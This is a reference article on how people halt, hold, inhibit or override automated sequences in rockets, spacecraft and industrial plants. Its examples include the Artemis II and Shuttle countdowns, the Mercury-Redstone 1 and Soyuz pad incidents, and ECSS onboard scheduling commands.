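# Human override and halt authority in automated spacecraft and other safety-critical systems

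## Automatic schedules and the people who can stop them

Many safety-critical systems run on automatic schedules. Launch computers start a rocket's engines at a set point in the countdown, satellites carry out stored lists of commands while out of radio contact, and controllers in aircraft, reactors and chemical plants move valves and control surfaces automatically. People remain responsible for these systems and sometimes have to stop them. Human override and halt authority covers the buttons, commands and rules that let a person stop, block or take over an automatic action, and who may use them.

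The schedules are often mundane. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) describes the kind of list that a ground station sends to a satellite with little autonomy. The satellite runs the list without anyone on the ground having to intervene. It moves to a waypoint, rotates to a given attitude, takes images, turns its solar panels to the Sun to charge the batteries, points at the ground station's antenna and downloads its data.

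Engineers call the human side of this "supervisory control". A person receives information from a computer and gives it commands from time to time, while the computer runs the process. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The usual approach, she wrote, leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Stopping the automation is part of that responsibility, and it is needed rarely and often at short notice.

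### A valve at 12:00

Suppose software is scheduled to open a valve at 12:00 and start a pump at 12:01 to move fluid out of a tank. At 11:50 an operator sees a pressure reading that looks wrong and wants to keep the valve shut.

The software is a *sequencer*, meaning software or hardware that issues commands in a set order, each at a set time or when a set condition is met. The time or condition that starts a command is its *trigger*. Here the trigger is the clock reaching 12:00, but it could be a tank reaching a set pressure or a signal that an earlier step has finished. A *halt* is any human action meant to stop an automatic action before or while it runs, and the operator has several to choose from.

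- A *hold* pauses the sequence at a point from which it can continue. The valve stays shut and the pump stays off until somebody releases the hold.
- An *inhibit* blocks one command or function while the rest of the automation keeps running. The valve stays shut at 12:00, but the pump still starts at 12:01 and pushes against a closed line, unless the operator has thought to inhibit the pump as well.
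- An *abort* ends the planned operation and starts a prepared sequence that leads to safety. In this plant it might cut power to the pump, confirm that the valve is shut and vent the pipe.

An *override* is a human command that takes precedence over an automated system's commands. If an operator commands a valve shut while the automatic sequencer commands it open, the valve shuts. Designers must build in this ability, and they do not always do so. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA study of airliner cockpits, Billings (1991) compared two aircraft of the time. Pilots of the Airbus A320 could not exceed certain bank and pitch limits unless they switched off parts of the flight control computers or flew below the speeds and heights at which the limits applied. Pilots of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 could exceed its automatic limits by applying extra force to the controls. NASA requires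 its own crewed spacecraft to let the crew override the automation.

*Manual control* goes further than an override. A person steers or operates the system in place of the automation, for instance by turning the valve with a handwheel. The operator then has to do everything the sequencer would have done, including the steps it was handling correctly.

Whichever of these the operator chooses, the aim is a *safe state*, a condition the system can remain in without causing harm. This probably means a shut valve for a tank of fuel, but it may mean an open one for a tank of cooling water.

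### Consent and veto

The valve described so far works by *veto*, meaning that the automation acts unless a person stops it in time. The designers could instead have required *consent*, so that the automation would wait until the operator approved opening the valve.

The distinction between consent and veto goes back at least to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was meant to counter a popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not. In the wording of a later book by Sheridan, the human does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers a set of options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the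 human consents, and at level 6, it gives the human a restricted time to veto before it goes ahead. At levels 7 to 9, it acts first and informs the human afterwards, to a decreasing degree, and at level 10, it ignores the human altogether.

Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003), engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, adapted the idea to crewed spacecraft in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*. They used separate eight-level scales for four kinds of function: observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. A vehicle can therefore gather data with almost no human help but wait for approval before firing an engine. Their scale for acting distinguishes vetoes with a time limit fixed in advance from those whose limit depends on the situation. It also explicitly allows a human to override an action after the computer has carried it out, a point Sheridan's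 wording leaves open.

The practical difference shows when the operator is silent.

| Arrangement | Sheridan's scale | Proud and colleagues' scale for acting | Valve at 12:00 if the operator does nothing | What the operator must do to change that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 5 | 3 | Stays shut | Approve the opening |
| Veto | 6 | 4 and 5 | Opens | Object before the time runs out |
| Action first, human informed afterwards | 7 to 9 | 6 and 7 | Opens | Shut it again, after some fluid has escaped |

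An operator may be silent because she agrees, is dealing with another alarm, has left the room, or is speaking into a radio link that has failed. The sequencer receives no input in any of these cases, so it keeps the valve shut if it requires her consent and opens it if she only has a veto. The choice between consent and veto therefore depends largely on which mistake would be worse. Consent is the natural arrangement for a valve that releases fuel, because an unwanted opening is the greater danger. If the valve admits cooling water to an overheating vessel, however, waiting for an absent operator could destroy the plant.

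In aviation, Billings called these two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. He knew of only one case where consent was already built into an aircraft's automation. The A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. He liked management by consent because it keeps pilots aware of what the automation is about to do and gives them a chance to object. In the same study, he noted that Douglas had chosen not to fully automate any task on the MD-11 that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its flight, which is a sensible limit.

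Billings saw a weakness in relying on consent, though. The approval has to be informed, and he thought more research was needed on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. An operator who presses "approve" forty times a day without reading the screen will do the same at 12:00. The valve is then nominally at level 5 but opens much as it would at level 6, without even the time that level 6 allows for a veto.

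A veto works only if the operator has enough time to use it and does so. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan discuss the Patriot air-defence missile in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In its automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, which they judged too short to sort out false targets or to check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

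The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" correspond roughly to consent and veto, but they are looser. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, for example, defines a human-in-the-loop system as one that does what a human tells it to, and a human-on-the-loop system as one that a human oversees and may override. Neither definition specifies what happens when the human is silent.

### What a spacecraft may do without approval

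Spacecraft designers have strong reasons to let a craft act without human approval, since signals take time to travel and contact with the ground is intermittent. In *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, Baker and Phillips (2025) proposed six levels modelled on those for cars and aircraft. Each level specifies what the craft does by itself and what it leaves to the ground. Their levels apply to the craft as a whole, whereas those of Proud and colleagues apply to individual functions.

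| Level | What the craft may do without ground approval | What remains with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enter safe mode when it detects a fault | All analysis and every other action |
| 1 | Also report its own condition and surroundings | Nearly all action |
| 2 | Also forecast risks and draft remedies | Starting any remedy |
| 3 | Carry out its own remedies for faults and risks | Approving plans for the mission |
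| 4 | Carry out mission plans and report the results | Regular monitoring and a share in planning |
| 5 | Set its own mission parameters and plans, and carry them out | Occasional oversight |

Even at level 0, a spacecraft can take one action without approval, which is to enter *safe mode*. This automatic fallback maintains power, temperature and communication and suspends other work. If the spacecraft had to wait for permission, it might not survive until its next contact with the ground.

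Level 3 is the turning point. A level 3 spacecraft could shut the valve on detecting a leak and tell the ground later, but it would need approval before opening the valve as part of a new mission plan. A single number for the whole craft doesn't show that the need for consent varies with the purpose. An operator who wants to know whether not replying will stop an action has to ask about that particular action.

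At level 3 of Baker and Phillips's scale, the ground approves a mission plan, and at level 4 it reads about the plan's results. The scale has no level between them for a veto, where the craft would announce a plan and wait a fixed time for objections. A mission team could add such a wait, provided the craft stayed in contact throughout it. Baker and Phillips meant their levels mainly for explaining autonomy to lawmakers, officials and the public, so the gap is no argument against a veto. However, a level 4 rating is little help in judging whether anyone could stop a plan in time.

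### Four conditions for a halt to work

The authority to halt a machine is effective only if the halt reaches the machine, arrives in time, stays in force and ends in a safe state. These four conditions are this reference's own and do not come from a standard. They matter most under a veto, where the valve opens unless the operator stops it. Under consent, the operator can keep the valve shut by withholding approval, even if the communications link has failed. Once the valve has opened, a halt must meet all four conditions under either arrangement.

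A halt command must pass through several components to reach the machine. The operator's click goes from a screen through a network to the sequencer, and from there to the electronics that drive the valve. If the sequencer has frozen after sending its command, a halt sent to the sequencer has no effect, but a switch that cuts the valve's power may still work. A spacecraft must also be in view of a ground antenna to receive the command. To count as an override, the command must be one that the software cannot reject.

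Whether a halt takes effect in time depends on the total delay. Suppose the bad reading appears only at 11:59:30. The operator needs 12 seconds to notice it, 10 to decide and 3 to enter the command, and the equipment needs 1 second to act on it. The halt takes effect 26 seconds after the reading appears, at 11:59:56, four seconds before the valve is due to open. If the valve were on a distant spacecraft whose signals take 10 seconds each way, the reading would reach the operator 10 seconds late and the command would take another 10 seconds to arrive. The halt would then take effect at 12:00:16, when the valve had already been open for 16 seconds.

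The deadline may also be earlier than the schedule shows. The *last stop point* is the moment after which a sequence can no longer be halted safely, or at all. If the sequencer passes its command to the valve's own controller at 11:59:50 and nobody can recall it from there, even the operator on the ground is six seconds too late. According to guidance from the University of York on human control of autonomous systems, people can intervene only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. The 10 seconds for deciding are based on an operator who already understands what the reading means.

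A halt that arrives in time can still lapse. The valve may stay shut only while the operator holds down the button. The sequencer may treat the unopened valve as a fault and try again at 12:05, or a backup computer may take over with its own copy of the schedule, which does not include the halt. One remedy is a *latched stop*, which stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, as emergency-stop standards require for industrial machinery. The operator also needs to know beforehand what the sequencer will do when a hold ends. If the operator releases the hold at 12:20, the sequencer may open the valve at once because 12:00 has passed, or it may shift the whole schedule by the length of the pause.

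The last condition is that the halt must leave the system in a safe state. If the pump is running when the operator wants the valve shut, closing it may burst the pipe, so the safe course is to stop the pump first. Someone has to work out this abort sequence in advance, because there is seldom time to do it on the spot. Cutting the power isn't always safe either, because the spring in an unpowered valve pushes it open or shut, depending on which the designer chose. A spacecraft in orbit can't switch everything off and wait for help, because it still needs heat, electricity and a working radio, so its fallback mode keeps these running.

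## Stopping a launch countdown

A launch countdown is a long automatic schedule with planned stops, called holds. The countdown NASA (2026) published for Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, began about 50 hours before liftoff and used two clocks. The "L minus" clock shows the time left until liftoff. The "T minus" clock shows progress through the sequence of events and stops during a planned hold, while the L minus clock keeps running.

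The Artemis II countdown had three long built-in holds, of 2 hours 45 minutes, 1 hour 10 minutes and 30 minutes. Such holds let the launch team finish late work without missing the launch time, and aim for a precise launch window. The first two were 30 minutes shorter in the plan for a fuelling rehearsal in early February (NASA, *Countdown Begins for Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal*, 2026). NASA lengthened them after fuelling and the final work on the crew capsule ran late in that rehearsal.

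People also give their consent during the holds. During the longest one, about 11 hours before launch, the team decides whether to start filling the tanks. During the last one, the launch director asks each part of the team whether it is "go" or "no-go" for the final ten minutes, known as the terminal count. If nobody restarts the clock, the rocket stays on the pad. Once the terminal count is running, the launch no longer needs people's approval, but they can still stop it. Bob Sieck, a former launch director of the Space Shuttle, told students at MIT that the Shuttle had no launch button. An operator at the back of the control room typed the liftoff time into a computer, and the rest was "a hands-off operation".

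### Commit criteria and the poll

Engineers write *launch commit criteria*, the limits that the rocket and ground equipment must meet before launch, in advance so that the team doesn't have to decide in the last minutes which readings are acceptable. A criterion may require a voltage to lie between two values or a valve to show as closed. According to Sieck, the Shuttle had roughly 500 criteria, supported by thousands of measurements. About 150 people in the control room reported on their own subsystems, and any of them could declare a no-go.

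Setting the limits beforehand lets engineers argue about difficult cases without time pressure. The Shuttle team could still discuss some questions during the countdown, and weather always involved judgement. In the last five minutes, however, the team would not waive a limit, even if an engineer could explain why the reading was harmless. It would *scrub* the launch instead, which meant postponing it by at least a day.

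Engineers dealt with two such questions on Artemis II's launch day, 1 April 2026. According to NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026), at 5 p.m. they were working on a fault in the link to the flight termination system, which lets ground staff destroy a rocket that veers off course. The launch was no-go without assurance that the system would work. The engineers devised a test and had resolved the problem by 5:15. They also looked into a battery sensor on the crew's escape system that read hotter than expected, and concluded that the sensor was probably wrong. The team then extended the hold at T-10 minutes to finish its preparations. Launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson conducted the poll at about 6:22, and the rocket lifted off at 6:35.

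### A sequencer that can stop the count

During the terminal count, the *ground launch sequencer*, software in the launch control centre, issues the commands, checks the measurements and can stop the count by itself. It covers nearly all the commit criteria in the final phases, according to NASA's *New Ground Launch Sequencer Software Demonstrated in Launch Control Center*.

The Shuttle had an earlier sequencer with the same name. A 1999 version of NASA's *Ground Launch Sequencer Description Document* describes how it worked. The software ran through a numbered list of steps, each with an earliest countdown time, and compared measurements with their limits as it went. After a failed check, the count usually continued to the next of several set points, such as T-5 minutes or T-31 seconds, and held there. This gave the engineers early warning and some time to fix the fault. Some checks required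 only a certain number of sensors in a group to give a good reading, so one bad sensor did not necessarily stop a launch. The sequencer also stopped the count if a step came later than the schedule allowed.

The Artemis sequencer used this power in the February rehearsal. The team had spent several hours on a hydrogen leak at the connection where fuel enters the rocket's core stage. AmericaSpace's *What Happened at Artemis-2 Wet Dress Rehearsal, and What is Next* (2026) put the limit for the leak at 16% and the readings at 12 to 14%, so the count could go ahead. The schedule called for the sequencer to start pressurising the tanks at T-6 minutes. The leak rose quickly, and the sequencer automatically stopped the count (NASA, 2026). Space.com's *NASA had 3 years to fix fuel leaks* put the stop at T-5 minutes 15 seconds. If pressurisation began on schedule, the leak went from within its limit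 to above it within about 45 seconds. A person watching the screen might also have caught this in time.

### Hold, cutoff and recycle

People sometimes use "hold" for any stop in a countdown. The Shuttle document is stricter, and its terms are useful for other rockets too.

- A *hold* lasts until an operator enters a command to resume.
- A *cutoff* is a manual command that ends the current run of the count.
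- A *breakout* is what the sequencer does after a cutoff, or after certain failed checks of its own. It suspends the normal sequence and starts another one that makes the vehicle safe, so it is a kind of abort.
- To *recycle* is to set the clock back to an earlier point and run the steps again. After a breakout, the Shuttle count had to go back to T-20 minutes or earlier.

For Artemis II, the team's options depended on how late the clock stopped.

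| Where the clock stops | What the team can do next |
|---|---|
| At T-6 minutes | Hold for as long as the launch window lasts, less the 6 minutes needed to launch, then continue |
| Between T-6 minutes and T-1 minute 30 seconds | Hold for up to 3 minutes and continue, or recycle to T-10 minutes |
| After T-1 minute 30 seconds, before the rocket's own sequencer takes over | Recycle to T-10 minutes, if enough of the window remains |
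| After the rocket's own sequencer takes over | End the attempt for that day |

The options shrink because a rocket this close to launch can't wait for long. On the Shuttle, one reason, according to Sieck, was that the propellant next to the engines began to warm up from T-5 minutes, and the engines were certified to start only if it was within a certain range of temperature and density. The count could then pause for four or five minutes at most. A hold this late isn't a fully safe state, because the team has to continue or back out before time runs out.

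In the first February rehearsal, NASA planned to practise holding for three minutes at T-1 minute 30 seconds, continuing to T-33 seconds, recycling to T-10 minutes and running the count again. The leak ended the rehearsal before it got that far. The team completed two terminal counts in a second rehearsal on 19 February, according to Starlust's *NASA successfully concludes second wet dress rehearsal for Artemis II despite hiccups* (2026).

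### The handover at T-33 seconds

At T-33 seconds, the ground launch sequencer sends the rocket a command called "go for automated launch sequencer", which includes the launch time. The *automated launch sequencer* is a mode of the flight software, which runs on three identical computers at the top of the core stage. NASA engineers described it to Sloss after the first Artemis launch (Sloss 2023, *NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch*). From T-30 seconds, the flight software starts the rocket's remaining systems, checks that the rocket meets its commit criteria and arms the boosters' ignition. It then starts the four main engines, and at T-0 it sends the command that fires the two solid rocket boosters. Artemis II used the same variant of the rocket.

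Before the handover, the launch team can hold or recycle the count, and the ground sequencer can stop it automatically. After the handover, the flight software can still stop the count if the rocket fails one of its criteria, but nobody can resume or recycle it that day. According to NASA's countdown for Artemis II, the ground sequencer still sends a command at T-10 seconds for the engines to start, although in Sloss's account the flight software starts them. Both can be true if the ground's command is a permission, as it was on the Shuttle. The published countdown doesn't list a manual cutoff for these last seconds, so it's unclear whether a controller could still have stopped Artemis II by hand.

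On the Shuttle, a controller could stop the countdown with a cutoff switch, even after the ground sequencer handed over to the onboard computers at T-31 seconds. According to Sieck, the switch's command would stop everything within 10 to 20 milliseconds, at any point during engine start. After the handover, the ground sequencer also continued to check such things as the bolts that held the boosters to the launch platform, and it sent the onboard computers a final "go" at T-10 seconds.

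The switch worked faster than the person using it could react. The Shuttle's three main engines started at about T-6.6 seconds, so an operator who saw a problem with them had to understand it, decide what to do and press the switch in the few seconds that remained. Sieck said that computers made the critical checks in the last seconds because he didn't like to put people in that position.

Between 1984 and 1994, those checks stopped five Shuttle launches after engine start. Each time, the onboard computers detected a problem and shut the engines down. The last of these pad aborts, STS-68 in August 1994, came less than two seconds before liftoff. The main engines start early so that the computers can check them before the boosters fire. Artemis does the same. Its engines, which come from the Shuttle programme, start about six seconds before liftoff and are at full throttle when the boosters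 ignite, according to their maker, L3Harris (2026).

A Shuttle launch could be stopped only until the solid boosters ignited, and the same applies to Artemis. The main engines burn liquid propellant and stop when their valves close, but a solid booster holds its fuel and oxidiser in one solid mass and, once lit, burns until the propellant is gone. On Artemis, the boosters supply more than 75% of the thrust at liftoff. On the Shuttle, the onboard computers lit the boosters and released the bolts holding them down within a couple of milliseconds of each other. A controller who pressed cutoff a moment later could not have kept the vehicle on the pad, even if the main engines had shut down. The cable that carried the cutoff command also disconnected from the vehicle at liftoff.

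### An engine cutoff that started the next step

A rocket that has stopped on the pad may still be dangerous. Its tanks are full, its batteries are running, and it may carry explosive devices and small rockets that are ready to fire. On Mercury-Redstone 1, an uncrewed test flight in November 1960, the engine stopped, but the capsule's sequencer then continued to its next steps.

NASA's *MR-1*, part of the agency's official history of the Mercury programme, reports that the engine ignited on schedule at 9 a.m. on 21 November. The rocket rose four or five inches at most, then settled back on its fins when the engine shut down. The escape tower, a small rocket meant to pull the capsule clear in an emergency, then took off alone, climbed 4,000 feet and landed about 400 yards away. Three seconds after the tower fired, the capsule's parachutes began to come out. They ended up hanging beside the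 rocket, with the capsule still on top.

No person had halted the engine. Two days later, the NASA official George Low reported the likely cause, which engineers still had to confirm by tests. A plug with two prongs connected the rocket's tail to the ground equipment, and one prong came out about half an inch before the other. The Mercury-Redstone was heavier than the Redstone missile it was based on and rose more slowly, so the time between the two disconnections was longer, 21 milliseconds. During that interval, the rocket had no electrical ground connection, and a relay had just enough time to close. The relay sent the normal cutoff signal, which should have come at the end of the engine's burn.

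This signal triggered the capsule's sequencer, which discarded the escape tower. That was the correct response to the signal, because the capsule no longer needs the tower after a normal burn. According to the history, the capsule's sequence system performed perfectly. The fault was in the design, which treated engine shutdown as proof that the rocket had flown, even though the burn should have lasted about 140 seconds. A human halt of the engine could cause the same problem in any system where a later step depends only on the engine stopping.

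Nobody could make the rocket safe straight away. Its destruct system would stay armed until the battery ran down the next morning. The explosive devices on the capsule were also armed, including the rockets for separating it from the booster and slowing it down in orbit. A strong wind could have caught the main parachute and pulled the rocket over. The next day, Walter Burke of McDonnell, which built the capsule, volunteered to lead the squad that disarmed it.

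Engineers then added a longer ground cable to keep the rocket electrically grounded until all the plugs had come out. They also altered the rocket's circuits so that a cutoff signal could reach the capsule only after 130 seconds of thrust. This prevented an accidental engine signal from releasing the capsule earlier in the flight, when separation required an abort signal sent by a person on the ground.

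### An escape system that fired after the launch was off

Six years later, on 14 December 1966, a booster ignition failure ended an attempt to launch an uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft from Baikonur. Crews were working on the rocket when its escape system fired and pulled the capsule away, according to the encyclopedia article *Soyuz 7K-OK No.1*, and the exhaust started a fire. Encyclopedia Astronautica puts the firing 27 minutes after the aborted attempt. The spacecraft had wrongly detected a launcher failure, and the rocket was still fueled. A launch record on the site Outrocket, *Soyuz 7K-OK*, adds that the third stage's propellant ignited, the rocket exploded and one person died.

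These short secondary accounts are less reliable than the official history of the Mercury flight. They differ on whether one booster or several failed to ignite, but in all of them the escape system fired well after the launch had failed, while people were making the rocket safe.

The failed launch had stopped the engines but had not disarmed the escape system. Its failure detector and the circuit that fired the escape rocket must still have had power. The cause of the false alarm is less certain. A common explanation is that gyroscopes in the launcher were still spinning. A gyroscope keeps its direction while the Earth turns, so after half an hour an upright rocket would appear to have tilted, and the system treated a large tilt as a sign of failure. If this is right, the apparent tilt was steadily growing toward the level that would trigger the escape system while the crews approached,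 though the rocket looked no different.

### Making a rocket safe after a scrub

After a countdown stops on a crewed rocket, the astronauts may still need the escape system for as long as they sit on top of full tanks. Switching it off immediately could leave them without a way out. But an armed escape rocket is a hazard to the workers who come to open the hatch, so the order in which the team disarms systems matters.

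The published countdown for Artemis II gives an idea of how much there is to undo. During the terminal count, the rocket and the ground equipment go through these changes:

- At T-8 minutes, the arm through which the crew boarded swings away.
- At T-6 minutes, Orion, the crew's spacecraft, arms the explosive devices it needs for the climb and switches to its own power.
- At T-5 minutes 20 seconds, the escape system becomes available.
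- At T-4 minutes 30 seconds, the flight termination system is armed.
- At T-4 minutes, the core stage's auxiliary power units start.
- From about T-2 minutes to T-1 minute 30 seconds, the upper stage, the boosters and the core stage switch to internal power.

If the clock stops at T-1 minute, all of these changes have already happened. Cutting ground power would not turn the rocket off, because it is running on its own power by then.

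On the Shuttle, the ground sequencer began safing automatically. In a breakout, it first stopped the onboard launch sequencer, which could otherwise have continued the launch. The software also recorded how far the count had progressed and used this to choose which functions to reverse. If the engines had begun to start, it also used a signal from the vehicle. The engineers at each console received one message when the breakout began and another when the automatic safing was complete. Before T-9 minutes, the sequencer had no safing steps to perform.

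The Shuttle's launch teams also practised with the crew about two weeks before a flight, when astronauts boarded the vehicle for a simulated countdown without propellant. The countdown ran to within a few seconds of liftoff and ended in a simulated abort. The team then made the vehicle safe and the crew climbed out.

After a countdown stops, tanks full of liquid hydrogen and oxygen take longer to make safe than switches do. When the sequencer stopped the Artemis rehearsal in February, procedures prepared for that kind of stop began immediately. Blackwell-Thompson said afterwards that the hydrogen concentration around the leak came down, and the team began draining the tanks later that evening.

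## Stopping a stored command sequence in flight

After launch, a spacecraft mostly carries out commands that controllers loaded hours or days earlier. To halt one, a controller has to reach the spacecraft by radio before the command runs and know what the other stored commands will do without it.

A *time-tagged command* is one that the onboard computer sends to the equipment at a time stored with the command. In a sequence with relative times, each command follows the previous one after a set interval. The computer holds other steps until a condition is met, such as an altitude or a distance from another spacecraft.

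The difference matters when a step is late. Suppose an operator delays the valve in the earlier example from 12:00 to 12:10. If the pump has a time tag, it still starts at 12:01. If its command is set for one minute after the valve's, it starts at 12:11. If the pump waits for a sensor to show that the valve is open, it starts when the sensor does so, and never starts if the sensor has failed.

### A spacecraft that is mostly out of contact

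NASA's Carruthers Geocoronal Observatory, launched in September 2025, takes ultraviolet images of the hydrogen around Earth from more than a million kilometres away. It works from time-tagged commands. According to *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (Craig, Immel and colleagues, 2026), scientists at the University of Illinois plan the observations, including where to point, which filter to use and how long to expose. Controllers at the University of California, Berkeley, turn the plan into commands, check them against the spacecraft's limits and load them into its memory. Stored commands also configure the radio and carry out engine firings. Once the spacecraft had passed its initial checks, the team expected to send commands for immediate execution mainly in an emergency or when adjusting the instrument.

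A radio signal takes only about five seconds to reach Carruthers, but controllers may wait much longer for an antenna. NASA's Deep Space Network gives them about 12 hours of contact a week, or 7% of the time, spread over several sessions. If a command is due at 3 a.m. on Wednesday and the last session before then ends on Tuesday afternoon, controllers can't stop the command in response to a fault that appears on Tuesday evening unless they get extra antenna time.

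### Blocking, deleting and delaying commands

*Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (ECSS, 2016) defines a common set of stop commands that European missions can choose from. Space agencies and industry agreed on this standard through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Every service in it is optional, so a particular spacecraft may have only some of them. The details may change, since a draft revision went out for public review in December 2024 (ECSS, 2024).

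In this standard, the onboard schedule is a list of commands with release times. When a time arrives, the software sends the command to the program that will carry it out, then deletes it from the list. It does not check whether earlier commands worked, so it would still start a pump after a valve had jammed shut.

Controllers can disable the whole schedule. On some spacecraft, they can also disable a *sub-schedule*, which holds the commands for one operation, or a *group*, which typically holds those for one piece of equipment. Disabling only part of the schedule is an inhibit. ESA's *On the Use of the Herschel/Planck Mission Time Line* (2003) cites a requirement that controllers of the two space telescopes be able to block a chosen subset of commands in the running timeline.

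While a schedule is disabled, the software deletes each command as it falls due instead of sending it or holding it for later, and the standard does not require the spacecraft to report the deletion to the ground. Suppose a controller disables the schedule at 11:59 and enables it again at 12:00:30. The command to open the valve fell due during the pause and was deleted, but the pump still starts at 12:01 and pushes against a closed line. Deleting the commands does prevent a backlog of old ones from being released all at once when the schedule is enabled. After such a pause, controllers should request a list of the remaining commands, if the spacecraft's designers included that function.

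*Time-shifting* is closer to a true hold. It adds a fixed interval to the release times of all or selected commands, so the valve and the pump stay a minute apart. The interval can be negative, but the software rejects the whole request if any command would fall in the past or too close to the present. Commands that switch on the radio should usually keep their original times, because delaying the spacecraft's schedule by two hours doesn't move a ground antenna booking from 15:00 to 17:00.

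Controllers can also delete commands individually or by time period, sub-schedule or group. Resetting the schedule deletes everything in it and leaves it disabled, but also enables all the groups. If controllers had disabled the camera's group because the camera was faulty, they would have to disable that group again before running a new schedule.

In other respects, the standard requires somebody to enable a schedule or sub-schedule before its commands can run. The schedule is disabled whenever its software starts up, and each sub-schedule is disabled when it is created.

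None of these operations affects an action that has already begun. Once the schedule releases a command, another program carries it out. If a controller disables the schedule a second after it releases a command to open a valve, the valve still opens, and the controller has to send a separate command to close it.

### Stopping an onboard procedure

A list of timed commands can't react to events, so controllers who need that can use an *onboard control procedure*, which ECSS (2010) defines as a program that is easy to load, run and replace on board. The procedure can read measurements, wait for events, repeat actions and choose between alternatives. Engineers divide it into steps.

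When a controller *suspends* a procedure, the software finishes the current step, or continues to the end of a later step the controller has named, and then freezes. When the controller resumes the procedure, it continues from the same place. *Stopping* a procedure also lets the step finish, but the procedure then has to start again from the beginning. *Aborting* it freezes the remaining instructions without waiting for the step to end. Unlike an abort in a launch countdown, the standard's abort command does not start a sequence that leads to safety, so if the procedure has opened a valve and was about to close it, the valve stays open.

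Waiting for the end of a step lets engineers keep related actions together, such as opening a valve and closing it again, but it delays the halt. The standard counts a procedure that is waiting for an event as running. If it is waiting mid-step for a signal that never comes, a command to suspend or stop it will presumably wait too, and the controller has to abort it instead.

Controllers therefore need to confirm that a procedure has stopped. *Suspend or resume an OBCP* (Manganelli, 2010) gives the instructions for doing this with an onboard control procedure (OBCP) on Herschel. In July 2008, the team added a check that the spacecraft had reported the event "OBCP Suspended".

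| Operation in the ECSS standard | Effect on what has not yet run | Effect on what is under way | How to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the schedule or part of it | Deleted unsent if it falls due while disabled | None | Enable it and reload whatever was lost |
| Delete commands | Removed | None | Load them again |
| Time-shift commands | Runs later or earlier | None | Continues by itself |
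| Suspend a procedure | Frozen | The step finishes first | Resume from the same place |
| Stop a procedure | Frozen | The step finishes first | Start again from the beginning |
| Abort a procedure | Frozen | The step is cut short, but commands already sent carry on | Start again from the beginning |

Disabling the schedule does not stop a procedure that is already running. Another service, which must be disabled separately, sends a prepared command whenever the onboard software reports a particular event. If a controller disables only the schedule, the spacecraft may still start a new procedure a minute later because a temperature has crossed a limit.

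### Starliner's three sequencers

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, relies much more on steps that wait for a trigger. *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise et al., 2021) describes its design. NASA flight directors wrote the paper, and their colleagues helped design the automation and would operate the capsule for Boeing. NASA had asked for a spacecraft that could fly by itself but let its crew override the automation in every phase of flight.

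Three sequencers control the capsule from launch until it powers down after landing. One handles movement along its path, another pointing, and the third general operations. They issue the same commands that ground controllers can send. Their triggers include the distance to the station, the altitude and the time since an earlier action. During the climb, the capsule's software mostly monitors while the Atlas V rocket steers.

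The sequencers run independently but have to work together. Each issues its own commands for a *burn*, an engine firing that changes the orbit. The capsule must be pointing the right way when the engines start, and the general systems must be ready, so a person who halts one sequencer during a burn has to consider the other two.

Controllers on the ground can intervene in several ways without rewriting the plan. They can inhibit a single instruction, which helps if engineers discover a hardware or software fault too late to correct it before launch. Controllers also found in training that they might have to inhibit a step and do its work manually, for instance if the automation was about to switch off the last working unit of a pair. A training run showed that inhibiting a step requires care, because later steps may depend on its trigger.

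Controllers can also force the sequencer to carry out an instruction and move on without detecting that the instruction's condition has been met. Without this command, a failed sensor could leave the sequencer waiting indefinitely for something that had already happened. The command replaces the sensor's reading with a person's judgement, so it is safe only if the crew or the ground can confirm the condition another way.

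A third command, "GoTo", lets the capsule jump from one sequence to another. The operations team prepared sequences for normal work, such as the approach to the station, and for emergencies. One emergency sequence landed the capsule, and another broke off the approach and took it to a safe parking orbit. If a fire broke out, the crew, the ground or the software could fully abort by jumping straight to the landing sequence. Controllers also planned to use GoTo in a test, jumping into the abort sequence at a convenient point far from the station, letting it finish and then returning the capsule to the normal sequence.

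For some operations, ground controllers have to exit the automation completely, act, and then resume it. Dempsey and colleagues write that this transition was so complex that it was limited to calm phases, such as coasting. While Starliner coasts, its engines are off and it stays on a predictable path, which gives controllers time to send commands and check the result. During a burn, a delay of seconds changes the orbit. Controllers would have to take control of the engines and the pointing while both were in use, through a radio link that might drop out, and then resynchronize the three sequencers.

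In a calm phase, controllers have more ways to respond to space debris. At first, the plan for a possible collision was to abort to a parking orbit below and ahead of the station and dock a day later. In training, controllers found that they could sometimes let the capsule coast until the debris had passed and then resume the automation. The onboard software would calculate a new route to the station from wherever the capsule was. A list of time-tagged commands wouldn't allow this, because its times and burns assume that the spacecraft has kept to the original plan.

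### Why controllers could not simply send a new plan

In principle, the ground could send Starliner an entirely new flight plan at any time. The operations team controlled the file of instructions for the sequencers, which was written in readable English. But a changed plan might contain new mistakes. Everyone responsible had to agree to it, and engineers then had to test it in a ground simulator, both for a normal flight and for many possible failures. Approval and testing normally took many months, while the flight from launch to docking took one to three days. The team regarded sending a new plan during the flight as a last resort.

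Smaller changes were quicker. Engineers could alter a limit or a starting value in a separate parameter file, and in some situations they needed to have the update ready within four hours. The edit itself took moments. They spent most of the time checking that the right number was in the right place, and they might have to run the software in a simulator for several hours.

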